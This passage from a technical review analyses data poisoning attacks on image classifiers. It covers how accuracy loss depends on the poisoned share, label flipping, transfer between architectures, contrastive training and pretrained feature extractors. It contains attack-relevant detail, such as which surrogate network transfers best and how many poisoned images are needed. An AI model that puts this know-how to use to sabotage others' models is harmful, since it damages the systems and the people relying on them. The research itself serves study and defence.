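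Standard training on the resulting images reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.86% to 10.39%, a loss of 83.47 points. CUDA reduced it to 21.89% in the same experiment. The images also look better than CUDA's. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their structural similarity to the originals was 0.775, compared with 0.561 for CUDA, where 1 means identical. Blurring the images twice with random filters of the same combined size did less damage on the same subset, so larger filters alone do not explain the greater damage.

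The paper predates PIL, so it doesn't compare the two methods. It also sets no limit on how much its own method can change a pixel. Images with a similarity of 0.775 still differ noticeably from the originals, and clipping to 8/255 removed nearly all of CUDA's effect. Until someone applies the same limit to the restored images, the 83-point loss can be compared with CUDA's 72-point loss in the same test, but not with the losses from methods that change no pixel by more than 8/255.

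## How the loss changes with the share of poisoned data

Perturbing every CIFAR-10 training image typically lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 60 to 80 points, but perturbing 80% of the images lowers it by only about 6 to 12 points. Most of the loss appears only when almost no clean images are left. This matters for anyone who uses perturbations to protect pictures, because a company that scrapes them will often also have clean pictures from other sources or from before the protection began.

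### Partly perturbed datasets

Huang and colleagues applied their error-minimising noise to only a randomly chosen part of CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues did the same with a simplified version of TGDA, which perturbs existing images to raise the victim's training loss and sets no explicit bound on the change. The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18 in both series of experiments. The last column comes from Fowl and colleagues, who trained networks on only the clean part.

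| Perturbed share | Clean images left | Error-minimising noise | Simplified TGDA | Clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.56% |
| 20% | 40,000 | 94.38% | 93.22% | 93.90% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 93.10% | 92.80% | – |
| 50% | 25,000 | – | – | 92.48% |
| 60% | 20,000 | 91.90% | 91.85% | – |
| 80% | 10,000 | 86.85% | 85.77% | 87.90% |
| 90% | 5,000 | – | – | 82.30% |
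| 100% | 0 | 19.93% | 16.65% | – |

(The error-minimising series is the one that Lu and colleagues print. Its last value matches the original 2021 result to the hundredth, so it is probably the original series and not an independent repeat.)

With 80% of the images perturbed, both networks score within about two points of a network trained on only the clean images. The comparison is rough because the last column comes from a different laboratory, but it suggests that most of the 8 or 9 points lost at this share come from having fewer clean images.

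### Training on the clean part alone

Perturbing part of a dataset can lower accuracy in two ways. The network has fewer clean images to learn from, and it may also learn something wrong from the perturbed ones. To separate these effects, researchers train a second network on the clean images alone and compare it with the network trained on the full dataset. If the network trained on the full dataset is more accurate, the perturbed images helped. If the two are equally accurate, the perturbed images made no difference, and if the second network is more accurate, they did harm.

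Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful poison. Liu and colleagues want a network trained on 30% clean and 70% perturbed images to perform as though it had seen only the clean 30%. Fowl and colleagues call a poison effective if adding it does not significantly raise accuracy above what the clean images alone give. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who introduced autoregressive noise in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), set a harder test by requiring the added poisoned images to lower accuracy.

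PIL, the 2026 method of Liu and colleagues, gives a good example at an 80% share:

- A ResNet-18 trained on all 50,000 clean images reached 92.11%.
- Trained on 10,000 clean and 40,000 perturbed images, it reached 83.10%.
- Trained on 10,000 clean images alone, it reached 80.04%.

Perturbing the 40,000 images appears to lower accuracy by 9.01 points. Deleting them would have lowered it by 12.07, so the perturbed images still improved accuracy by 3.06 points, or 306 of the 10,000 test pictures.

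At a 90% share, adding the 45,000 perturbed images improved accuracy about as much as adding 2,700 clean ones would have. The mixture reached 74.81%, compared with 68.78% for its 5,000 clean images alone and 80.04% for 10,000 clean images. The 2,700 figure is estimated by linear interpolation between those two controls. Liu and colleagues likewise estimate that the perturbed images were worth fewer than 5,000 clean ones.

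The table below shows four of the eight perturbation methods tested on mixtures of clean and poisoned images, including the class-targeted version of error-maximising noise. The last column gives the range across five control runs on the clean images alone.

| Perturbed share | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | Autoregressive | PIL | Clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.95% | 91.41% | 91.91% | 91.18% | 90.39–91.78% |
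| 40% | 89.41% | 91.03% | 91.13% | 90.11% | 88.74–90.38% |
| 60% | 87.07% | 88.19% | 87.80% | 89.71% | 83.95–87.69% |
| 80% | 82.15% | 83.92% | 84.96% | 82.26% | 78.96–81.30% |
| 90% | 70.37% | 80.40% | 79.55% | 76.97% | 68.78–71.12% |
| 100% | 24.82% | 19.11% | 17.57% | 12.87% | – |

The PIL values differ slightly from those in the example because they come from separate runs. At a 70% share, two such runs gave accuracies of 83.72% and 87.18%, so a difference of two or three points between methods at one share is weak evidence that one is more effective. The controls, which use no perturbed images, also vary. With 25,000 clean images, four of the five control runs reached about 88%, while the fifth reached only 81.87%.

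Across all shares, however, the mixture did better than its control in 37 of the 45 comparisons for the five methods with these controls. It did worse in seven and equally well in one. In this set-up, the perturbed images usually helped a little.

### How the control can mislead

Part of this benefit may come from longer training. Over 100 epochs, a network trained on 5,000 images makes a tenth as many weight updates as one trained on 50,000. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues corrected for this by repeating the clean images until the set had its original size. With 20,000 clean images, the network reached 88.56%, more than any of the five controls without repetition and about the same as the PIL mixture's 88.43%. The control without repetition for that mixture reached 84.21%. The perturbed images, which make up 60% of the mixture, therefore appear to add about four points compared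 with that control and nothing compared with the one that repeats clean images.

The training procedure matters just as much. Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% accuracy with 5,000 clean images alone, more than 11 points above the best of the five controls in the 2026 experiments. A mixture in which 90% of the images carried error-maximising noise scored about 9 points above the 2026 control, but about 2 points below Fowl and colleagues' clean-only result. Comparing across laboratories is risky, but the second comparison agrees with Fowl and colleagues' own experiments, in which poisoned images did not significantly help and often did harm.

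*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* reports the clearest case of harm. Training on a clean 5% of the data gave about 75% accuracy, and adding the other 95%, perturbed with autoregressive noise, lowered it to about 66%. Each result comes from four trained networks, so a bad random seed is unlikely to explain the drop. In the 2026 experiments, autoregressive noise at a 90% share left accuracy well above the control, but that control reached only about 70% despite using twice as many clean images as the 5% baseline. A victim whose training procedure makes poor use of a small dataset therefore has more to gain from the perturbed images.

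Accuracy on ordinary test images may also miss some of the harm. In Liu and colleagues' tests with the fast gradient sign method, networks became more fragile as the share of perturbed images grew. With a 10% share of PIL images and a step of 1/255, the network trained on the mixture was 61.93% accurate under attack, about the same as the control at 61.84%. With a 90% share, it was more accurate than the control on clean images (74.81% against 68.78%) but much less accurate under attack (19.60% against 48.56%).

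### Why the clean images still work

Liu and colleagues explain the weak effect of partial perturbation with a short calculation. Let λ be the perturbed share, g_c the average gradient of the clean images and g_u that of the perturbed images. A training step of size s moves the weights by

−s [λ g_u + (1 − λ) g_c].

For a small step, the loss on the clean images then changes by

−s [λ g_c·g_u + (1 − λ) ‖g_c‖²].

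If the two gradients are at right angles, g_c·g_u is zero and only the second part remains, which always lowers the clean loss. With 80% of the images perturbed, each step lowers the clean loss a fifth as much as a step on only clean images would. But an epoch over 50,000 images has five times as many steps as one over 10,000, so over a whole run the network learns about as much from the clean images as it would without the perturbed ones.

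The evidence that the gradients from clean and perturbed images are at right angles is mixed. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Before training, the cosine was between 0.62 and 0.73, and for autoregressive noise it was 0.97 after the fourth epoch. After ten epochs, it was between −0.093 and 0.006 for all eight methods. The assumption therefore fails early in training, when perturbed images push the weights in much the same direction as clean ones. This may be one reason perturbed images help a little. The networks in this test had trained only on perturbed images, so the angles could be different in a mixture.

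Even a small negative cosine can matter when nearly all images are perturbed. If both gradients are equally long, the clean loss starts to rise once the cosine is below −(1 − λ)/λ, which is −0.25 at an 80% share but only −0.053 at 95%. Several methods had cosines of around −0.08 after ten epochs, which would be harmless at 80% and harmful at 95%. This shows why perturbed images could be useless at most shares and harmful at the highest. However, the formula can't fully explain the harm from autoregressive noise, whose measured cosine was −0.039. The gradients are also unlikely to be equally long, because those of the perturbed images shrink once the network has learned the pattern.

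All of this applies when the perturbed images are a random sample. Liu and colleagues also tested perturbing every bird picture in CIFAR-10 and no others. The network classified the other nine classes well but was close to guessing on birds, because it had no clean birds to learn from. If accuracy on birds falls from about 92% to 10%, overall accuracy falls by roughly 8 points. Perturbing the same share of images (10%) at random caused no measurable loss. So an attacker or photographer who controls every picture of one subject can do much more damage than someone who controls the same number of pictures spread over all subjects.

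### Random and consistent wrong labels

Labels are the simplest thing to poison, and the share of poisoned data again poorly predicts the damage. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that test accuracy on MNIST stayed above 90% after 100 randomly labelled examples were added for each clean one, which is a poison ratio of 10,000%, or a share of 99%.

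Counting the labels makes this less surprising. Suppose one of 101 pictures of the digit 7 has a reliable label, and the other 100 have labels drawn at random from all ten digits with equal probability. On average, ten of the random labels are also "7", so "7" appears 11 times and every other digit 10 times. A network that learns how often each label appears with such pictures will still predict "7".

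The correct label's lead of 11 to 10 is easy to lose by chance in a small sample. The lead grows in proportion to the number of similar pictures, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. By a rough calculation, the lead over any one other digit reaches twice the typical fluctuation at about 8,500 similar pictures, 84 of them with reliable labels. MNIST has far more than that, with about 6,000 clean images per digit, which would come with some 600,000 randomly labelled ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that the dataset has to grow as the correct labels become more diluted. They also describe the noise as reducing the effective batch size. At this dilution, a batch of 128 images contains only one or two clean examples on average.

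Random labels spread their influence over all the wrong classes, whereas an attacker who always gives the same wrong label concentrates that influence on one class. The next table shows how the labels of a typical class would divide in each case, assuming ten equally common classes and random labels drawn from all ten.

| Poisoned share | Equivalent ratio, if added | Random: correct / each wrong label | Consistent: correct / wrong label |
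|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 82% / 2% | 80% / 20% |
| 40% | 67% | 64% / 4% | 60% / 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 55% / 5% | 50% / 50% |
| 80% | 400% | 28% / 8% | 20% / 80% |
| 99% | 9,900% | 10.9% / 9.9% | 1% / 99% |

With random labels, the correct label remains the most common one in each class at every share below 100%, while a consistent flip makes the wrong label equally common at 50% and more common beyond that. An ideal learner with unlimited data would therefore lose no accuracy to random labels below 100%, but almost all of it to a consistent flip of more than half of each class. Rolnick and colleagues report that networks also withstood errors biased towards easily confused classes, but judging by the label counts, this can hold only while the correct label remains the most common one.

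Real networks do worse than the ideal learner, especially when they train for long. A ResNet-18 has enough weights to memorise the label of every CIFAR-10 training image, including the wrong ones. It tends to learn regularities shared by many images first and individual exceptions, such as randomly mislabelled images, later, so its test accuracy can peak early and then fall. With random labels on 20%, 40% or 80% of the images, a victim who keeps the weights from the last epoch may therefore lose much more accuracy than one who keeps those from the best epoch. If most of a class is given the same wrong label, stopping early helps far less, because that label is then one of the regularities the network learns first.

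### A flip that should have produced a tie

Lu and colleagues report a result that doesn't fit this count. They flipped labels on MNIST, with one poisoned image for every clean one, a 50% share. The fully connected network lost 0.1 points of accuracy, and the small convolutional network lost 0.07.

They give the flipping rule for their main comparison, at a 3% ratio, as y ← 10 − y. This swaps 1 with 9, 2 with 8, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6. It leaves 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which is not one of the ten digits, so the code must have handled zeros differently. At a 3% ratio, each swapped digit has about 33 correct labels for every wrong one, so one would expect a loss of a few hundredths of a point.

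At a 100% ratio, the same rule would give eight of the ten digits as many wrong labels as correct ones. The poison consists of relabelled copies of training images, so the training set would contain the same image of a 3 labelled once as "3" and once as "7", and nothing in the image would show which label was correct. If the network classified half the images of these eight digits correctly, and all the images of 0 and 5, its accuracy would be about 60%, a loss of nearly 40 points and hundreds of times the reported loss.

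The most likely explanation is that the 100% experiment used random labels. An appendix defines label flipping more generally, as drawing each new label with chosen probabilities, which allows for both random labels and a fixed rule. If the labels were drawn evenly from all ten digits, each digit's images would have the correct label 55% of the time and each wrong label 5% of the time, so a loss of a tenth of a point would be unsurprising. Lu and colleagues also compare their result with that of Rolnick and colleagues, who used random labels. Unless someone shows that the labels were flipped by a fixed rule, the result is evidence only that networks tolerate random labels.

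This weakens their argument that label flips rarely yield good target parameters for neural networks. A consistent flip at a ratio somewhat above 100% should produce a very inaccurate network, whose weights could serve as a target. An attacker can train this network privately, so none of the flipped images need to enter the victim's data.

### Adding poison and replacing clean images

When the attacker replaces clean images with perturbed ones, the loss grows slowly at first and then very fast. In the PIL series of Liu and colleagues, the first 40,000 perturbed images lowered accuracy by 9 points, the next 5,000 by 8, and the last 5,000 by 62. This is roughly the network's ordinary learning curve in reverse, because the main change is in the number of clean images. A network learns much more from its first few thousand CIFAR-10 images than from its last few thousand. Accuracy should start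 to fall earlier on tasks that need more data. When Fowl and colleagues trained on clean images alone and reduced them from 80% to 10% of the dataset, accuracy fell by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 19.5 on ImageNet.

When the attacker adds images, the victim keeps the whole clean set, so it loses no accuracy from having fewer clean images to train on. If the added images are merely useless, they should barely reduce accuracy, as happened with error-minimising noise. To do more damage, they have to push the weights away from the values that training on the clean images alone would produce.

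Images designed as poison cause most of the accuracy loss at low poisoning ratios. Gradient cancelling did most of its damage at a 3% ratio and gained little from further images, as the victim model approached the attack's target parameters. Lu and colleagues found that the accuracy loss from TGDA also grew with the ratio, but only modestly.

The two versions of TGDA show how much the loss depends on what the poisoned images are designed to do. Altering 20% of the training images with the simplified version lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.73 points, less than a third of the loss from the full attack, which added images at a 3% ratio. The full attack takes the victim's clean data into account, while the simplified version does severe damage only when the victim trains on nothing else.

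When the mislabeled images of each class all get the same wrong label, an attacker who can only add images needs twice as many of them as one who can change existing labels. In CIFAR-10, changing 25,000 labels, half of each class, makes wrong labels as common as correct ones. An attacker who can only add images needs 50,000 mislabeled copies to do the same, because all the correct labels remain.

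## Comparisons across network architectures and datasets

Most of the accuracy losses reported so far were measured on ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but a victim may train a different network on different images. Two results are fairly comparable only if they share the same attack, budget and training recipe. Clean accuracies also differ, so each loss has to be divided by the gap between clean accuracy and chance. Hardly any published comparisons meet all these conditions. The evidence suggests the dataset matters more than the network when the attacker adds images. When the attacker perturbs every image, accuracy falls close to chance for nearly all combinations of network and dataset, with one clear exception on larger images.

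### Gradient cancelling on three datasets

The small convolutional network is 99.13% accurate on clean MNIST, 89.13 points above the 10% expected from guessing. Gradient cancelling at a 3% poison ratio lowers its accuracy by 9.55 points, or 10.7% of that margin. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, guessing gets 0.5% right, and ResNet-34 starts 66.15 points above that. It loses 13.22 points, or 20.0% of its margin.

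The table shows this calculation for all the results Lu and colleagues reported in 2023 at a 3% ratio. The last two columns concern the target parameters.

| Network and dataset | Loss in points | Share of distance to chance | Same share at the target parameters | Part of the target's loss achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 22.97 | 27.9% | 86.1% | 32% |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 6.10 | 6.9% | 22.8% | 30% |
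| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 9.55 | 10.7% | 27.8% | 39% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.73 | 16.2% | 25.5% | 63% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 13.22 | 20.0% | 37.4% | 53% |

In percentage points, ResNet-18 loses slightly more accuracy than ResNet-34. As a share of the gap between clean accuracy and chance, ResNet-34 loses more, and damage increases from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet. The order reverses when damage is measured by the relative increase in errors, since the attack multiplies the MNIST network's errors by 12, ResNet-18's by 3.7 and ResNet-34's by 1.4. Scaling by the gap to chance is more useful here because it shows how much of what the network had learned is lost.

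However, some of the attacker's targets are more damaging than others. ResNet-34's target would remove 37.4% of the gap between its accuracy and chance, compared with 25.5% for ResNet-18. The poison takes ResNet-18 further towards its target than it takes ResNet-34, so ResNet-34's higher scaled loss on TinyImageNet comes entirely from its more damaging target. The attacker has an even larger advantage against logistic regression, because Lu and colleagues changed its weights by 100% of their original size to obtain the target, but changed those of the two MNIST networks by only 50%. A 50% change would have produced a target with a loss of 22.55 points instead of 70.87.

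Two other attacks, TGDA and gradient matching, don't depend on a chosen target. At a 3% ratio, the scaled losses for TGDA are 1.2% with the convolutional network on MNIST, 6.5% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 6.7% with ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet. For gradient matching, they are 2.3%, 7.1% and 8.4%. MNIST is again much harder to poison, but the difference between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is small.

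The network changes along with the dataset in all of these comparisons. The closest to a controlled test is from Lu and colleagues (2022), who ran TGDA on small convolutional networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The scaled loss was 1.2% on MNIST and 7.2% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only to 6.5%. The loss therefore varied nearly sixfold between datasets but little between networks, although the attacker also used a different kind of generator for each dataset. One plausible reason for the lower loss on MNIST is that handwritten digits are easy to separate, so many different sets of weights classify them correctly, and the poison has to change the weights a lot before mistakes appear.

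TinyImageNet also has less clean data per class, with 500 training images compared with the 3,500 used to train the CIFAR-10 network. At a 3% ratio, the attacker adds 15 images per class to TinyImageNet and 105 to CIFAR-10. Because earlier attacks weakened as the training set grew, some of TinyImageNet's vulnerability may come from having few images per class rather than from the content of the images.

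The ranking of the datasets also depends on unconfirmed results. Clipping pixel values to the valid range lowers the MNIST convolutional network's scaled loss to 6.6%, but its effect on the other two datasets is unknown. If the much smaller loss that Engstrom and colleagues found in their re-test is representative, the scaled loss on CIFAR-10 is about 1.2%, well below the MNIST figure.

### Convolutional and fully connected networks

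From their 2022 results on MNIST, Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are more robust than logistic regression, and that convolutional networks are more robust still. The TGDA results support this, with an accuracy loss of 1.50 points for the fully connected network and 1.11 for the convolutional one. Gradient cancelling reversed the order a year later, with a loss of 6.10 points for the fully connected network and 9.55 for the convolutional one.

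The next table shows the accuracy lost at larger poison ratios, in percentage points. Each cell lists the fully connected network first and the convolutional network second.

| Attack on MNIST | 3% ratio | 10% ratio | 100% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 1.50 / 1.11 | – | 5.49 / 4.76 |
| Gradient matching | 2.82 / 2.01 | 3.71 / 3.80 | 4.03 / 6.94 |
| Gradient cancelling, TGDA's weights as target | 1.39 / 0.98 | 1.55 / 2.10 | 4.99 / 4.68 |
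| Gradient cancelling, corrupted weights as target | 6.10 / 9.55 | 9.77 / 20.10 | 12.05 / 23.80 |

The convolutional network loses less accuracy than the fully connected network in five of the eleven comparisons and more in six. It tends to lose less when both losses are small and more when they are large. Under TGDA, the convolutional network seems more robust when measured by accuracy lost, but less robust when measured by the relative increase in error rate, which is 2.3 times its original value for the convolutional network and 1.8 times for the fully connected one.

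An experiment without any poisoned images gives a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues changed the weights of both networks directly, by a set percentage of their original size:

| Change to the weights | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, random | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 10%, random | 15.37 | 27.13 |
| 100%, random | 65.27 | 79.87 |
| 1%, chosen to do harm | 0.41 | 0.39 |
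| 10%, chosen to do harm | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 50%, chosen to do harm | 20.03 | 24.78 |
| 100%, chosen to do harm | 66.90 | 86.15 |

The convolutional network loses less accuracy than the fully connected one under small changes to the weights, but more under large ones. This may be partly because a convolutional network applies each filter weight at every position in the image, so one badly changed weight affects the output everywhere. An attack that aims for heavily corrupted weights can exploit this weakness, but TGDA apparently doesn't, even though it also moves the weights a long way.

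The choice of target also favours the attacker on the convolutional network, whose target has a much lower threshold τ(2). With the halved targets, which are easier to reach, the convolutional network still lost more accuracy, but the ratio of the two losses fell from 1.6 to 1.3. A better search for targets might close the rest of the gap, so neither design has yet been shown to have an advantage against a strong attack.

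### Poison crafted on one network and used on another

An attacker often doesn't know which network the victim will train. To see how much this matters, Lu and colleagues crafted TGDA poison on each of their three MNIST models and trained all three on each set of poisoned images. The losses in points at a 3% ratio were:

| Surrogate used to craft the poison | Victim: logistic regression | Victim: fully connected network | Victim: small convolutional network |
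|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Small convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison crafted on the convolutional network lowers accuracy on all three models: logistic regression, the fully connected network and the convolutional network itself. It lowers the fully connected network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison crafted on that network. Poison crafted on logistic regression has little effect on the two neural networks, and poison crafted on the fully connected network barely affects logistic regression. An attacker who has to guess the target's architecture should therefore use the convolutional network as the surrogate.

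Logistic regression loses more accuracy to poison crafted on a different model (3.22 points) than to poison crafted on logistic regression itself (2.79), which is surprising. The difference is about six times the 0.07-point spread that Lu and colleagues found between repeated TGDA attacks on logistic regression. If TGDA had found the best poison for logistic regression, no other poison could have done more damage. The matrix therefore reflects both how well the attack solved each optimisation problem and how well the poison transfers. Gradient cancelling causes a much larger loss, which confirms that far more damaging poison exists.

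The images crafted against logistic regression are also visibly altered, unlike those crafted against the two neural networks. Logistic regression has one weight per pixel for each class, so poison crafted against it may consist of pixel patterns that a network with several layers can learn to ignore. This would explain why that poison transfers badly, but not why poison from the convolutional network works so well on logistic regression.

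All nine results come from MNIST, and Lu and colleagues did not run the same test on CIFAR-10. Poison made using a small convolutional network may not work on a ResNet. The gradient cancelling attack might transfer even less well, because the attacker aims for one particular set of weights, and a network with a different design has no corresponding set.

### Whole-set perturbations on other networks

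When the attacker perturbs every training image, the choice of surrogate matters much less. The 2023 version of *APBench* tests four kinds of perturbation on five networks. ResNet-18 was the surrogate for error-minimising and robust error-minimising noise, while linearly separable patterns and autoregressive noise need no surrogate. SENet-18 adds a small module that adjusts the weight of each filter's output, and MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for phones. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after standard training on the perturbed images.

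| Perturbation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | SENet-18 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 20.78% | 14.41% | 13.60% | 15.62% | 13.89% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.47% | 16.26% | 20.99% | 20.83% | 21.45% |
| Linearly separable | 13.06% | 19.23% | 18.54% | 16.82% | 18.94% |
| Autoregressive | 11.74% | 11.83% | 13.68% | 13.36% | 13.43% |

Poisoning reduces every network's accuracy to between 11% and 22%. ResNet-18 reaches 94.32% when trained on clean data, so it loses between 74 and 83 percentage points. *APBench* gives no clean accuracy for the other four networks, but all of them normally exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, so their losses must be similar.

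Error-minimising noise does more damage to the four unfamiliar networks than to ResNet-18, the network it was crafted on. This fits the shortcut account, since a victim doesn't have to resemble the surrogate to learn an easy pattern. Results for this noise differ by at most 7.2 points between networks, but by more than 12 points between laboratories using ResNet-18, so the training recipe seems to matter at least as much as network design.

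Fowl and colleagues found a similar degree of transfer with error-maximising noise, which more than halved the accuracy of VGG19, GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 as well as ResNet-18. Both sets of experiments used only convolutional networks. Vision transformers don't use small sliding filters, so these results are only indirect evidence of how poisoning would affect them, especially for autoregressive noise.

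The choice of perturbation can affect accuracy much more than the choice of network. Hypocritical perturbations also lower the training loss within a bound of 8/255, but the attacker computes them on a fully trained surrogate, whose loss is already too low for the noise to reduce it much. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by training their surrogate only briefly. In *APBench*, hypocritical perturbations left ResNet-18 with 70.38% accuracy, a drop of only 24 points. One Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel in each image by any amount, left it with 14.69%.

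A larger perturbation budget adds almost no damage. Doubling the pixel bound to 16/255 changed the remaining accuracy from 20.78% to 18.74% for error-minimising noise and from 17.47% to 19.80% for the robust version. Linearly separable patterns became slightly less damaging when their length rose from 1.30 to 1.74. On CIFAR-10, the smaller perturbations are apparently strong enough for the network to learn the shortcut, so training without a defence is a poor way to compare budgets.

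### More classes and larger images

The same benchmark also tests ResNet-18 on three other datasets. Each cell gives the test accuracy after poisoning, followed by the accuracy lost as a share of the gap between clean accuracy and chance. The column headings give the clean accuracies.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 (94.32%) | CIFAR-100 (75.36%) | SVHN (96.03%) | ImageNet-100 (72.44%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
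| Error-minimising | 20.78%, 87% | 3.03%, 97% | 10.33%, 100% | 2.94%, 97% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.47%, 91% | 3.73%, 96% | 14.02%, 95% | 3.66%, 96% |
| Linearly separable | 13.06%, 96% | 2.56%, 98% | 12.16%, 97% | 38.52%, 47% |
| Autoregressive | 11.74%, 98% | 1.87%, 99% | 19.23%, 89% | – |

Error-minimising noise removes a larger share of what the network could learn on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The unscaled loss is slightly smaller on CIFAR-100 (72.3 points, against 73.5 on CIFAR-10), but the clean network also has less accuracy to lose there.

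"Chance" accuracy is ambiguous on SVHN because its classes are not equally common. Guessing uniformly at random among the ten digits would score 10%, but always answering "1" would score 19.6%, the share of test images showing that digit. Autoregressive noise leaves accuracy at 19.23%, which is no better than always answering "1", although it looks like an incomplete attack when compared with 10%.

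The two error-minimising methods remain effective on ImageNet-100, where images measure 224 × 224 pixels instead of 32 × 32. Linearly separable patterns leave the network with more than half of its above-chance accuracy, a much weaker result than Yu and colleagues' description of them as fast and effective would suggest.

The failure may come from the budget. The two error-minimising methods may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, so the total length of the change can grow with the image. For linearly separable patterns, the default in *APBench* is a fixed length of 1.30. On CIFAR-10, this is enough to change all 3,072 values by 6/255. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many, so the same length allows an average change of only about 0.85/255, less than one step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Keeping the change at 6/255 would require a length of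 about 9.1. The published settings list only the 1.30 value, although the size of the coloured blocks that form the patterns increases from 8 to 32 pixels.

The training recipe is another possible explanation. The ImageNet-100 augmentation includes random colour changes, which might disrupt patterns made of coloured blocks, while the CIFAR recipe uses only random crops and mirroring, and the SVHN recipe uses no augmentation. Rerunning the attack on ImageNet-100 with a length of 9.1, and again without the colour changes, would show which explanation is right.

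*APBench* reports training lengths inconsistently. Its main text gives 200 epochs for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 and 100 for SVHN, while its appendix lists 50 for the two CIFAR datasets, 100 for ImageNet-100 and 40 for SVHN. The near-total accuracy losses are too large for this discrepancy to change their meaning, but differences of a few percentage points between datasets could easily come from the training settings.

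The ImageNet-100 subset is also small, with 20,000 training images, or 200 per class. The benchmark tests larger images, but it doesn't show whether a model would rely on the shortcut as much if it were trained on millions of them, as a company's model might be.

### Training without labels

Many vision networks first learn from unlabelled images. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive learning method, makes two randomly augmented versions of each picture and trains the network to give similar outputs for both and different outputs for different pictures. The user then trains a linear classifier on these outputs with labelled images. MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, works on the same principle but compares each picture with a stored queue of earlier outputs.

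A pattern that marks every dog picture is much less useful to a network trained with a contrastive loss, because it doesn't help tell one dog picture from another. A pattern specific to one image can help if it survives augmentation. Contrastive poisoning therefore uses noise that lowers the contrastive loss, much as error-minimising noise lowers the ordinary one. The effect of contrastive poisoning largely disappears when the victim trains with labels. Transferable unlearnable examples are designed to work in both cases by adding a linearly separable pattern for each class. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* treats transfer between training methods, rather than between networks, as a more general form of the problem.

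In *APBench*, apparently on CIFAR-10, contrastive poisoning left ResNet-18 with 47.25% accuracy after SimCLR training and 53.78% after MoCo-v2. For transferable unlearnable examples, the figures were 57.10% and 66.73%. These accuracies are still far higher than those in the supervised tests above, most of which were below 25%. The transferable method does less damage under both contrastive methods, so designing an attack for both supervised and contrastive training evidently makes it weaker against the latter.

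*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* introduces another pair of attacks, AUE and AAP, meant to work with and without labels. AUE builds on error-minimising noise and AAP on error-maximising noise. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when part of the training set remains clean, with supervised training first in each cell and SimCLR second.

| Poisoned share | AUE | AAP, class-targeted | AAP, untargeted |
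|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.6% / 79.7% | 89.8% / 85.5% | 91.2% / 83.9% |
| 90% | 82.2% / 74.5% | 86.6% / 82.1% | 89.2% / 79.9% |
| 95% | 75.6% / 69.7% | 82.1% / 76.8% | 84.2% / 74.2% |

Networks trained with SimCLR have lower accuracy after poisoning, but they usually have lower clean accuracy too, so the lower accuracy alone doesn't show that contrastive learning is more vulnerable. Comparing each method's accuracy at different shares of poisoned images avoids this problem. Raising the share from 80% to 95% lowers accuracy by 7 to 12 points under supervised training and by 8.7 to 10 points under SimCLR. A small number of clean images therefore protects both kinds of network to a similar extent.

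At all three shares, the class-targeted version of AAP does more damage under supervised training, while the untargeted version does more under SimCLR. A photographer who doesn't know how a company will train its model therefore can't choose the better version in advance. AUE does more damage than either version throughout the table, so using it avoids this problem.

The effect of poisoning depends on the training task as well as the method. The multi-task experiment of Ye and colleagues showed that an accuracy loss measured on classification may not carry over to a network with the same architecture but a different purpose.

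### Pretrained networks

Instead of training from scratch, a user can start with a network that someone else trained on a large collection of clean images. In the simplest case, the user freezes all its layers except the last and trains only a new linear classifier, called the head. The frozen layers form a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x).

For an attacker who adds images, the problem is mathematically much easier when the earlier layers are frozen. The head is a linear model, so its loss is convex, and Lu and colleagues note that their theory extends directly to a fixed feature map. With two classes, the threshold τ has the same form but uses features instead of pixels, and the gradient on clean data is taken with respect to the head alone. A poisoning ratio of τ is enough to reach the target head if the attacker can produce any features they like, because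 the poisoned images no longer have to cancel the gradients of earlier layers.

The calculation also becomes much smaller. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, so a head for ten classes has 5,120 weights, not counting ten bias terms. The head's Hessian has about 26 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store, while the whole network's has about 120 trillion. An attacker who knows the extractor can therefore calculate quite precisely how changing the poison would shift the head.

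The difficulty is again finding valid images that produce the required features. Limits on the features can greatly increase the amount of poison needed, as the one-dimensional example in the theory section showed.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu et al.) tests attacks on victims that train a classification head on top of a pre-trained feature extractor. One approach changes the pixels directly. Another chooses a head that classifies poorly, finds features that would lead training to it, and then searches for images with those features. In the experiments, victims were more vulnerable when they applied the extractor to a different dataset from the one it was trained on. A plausible explanation is that features learned from other images separate the new classes less cleanly, which makes it easier for poisoned data to change the head.

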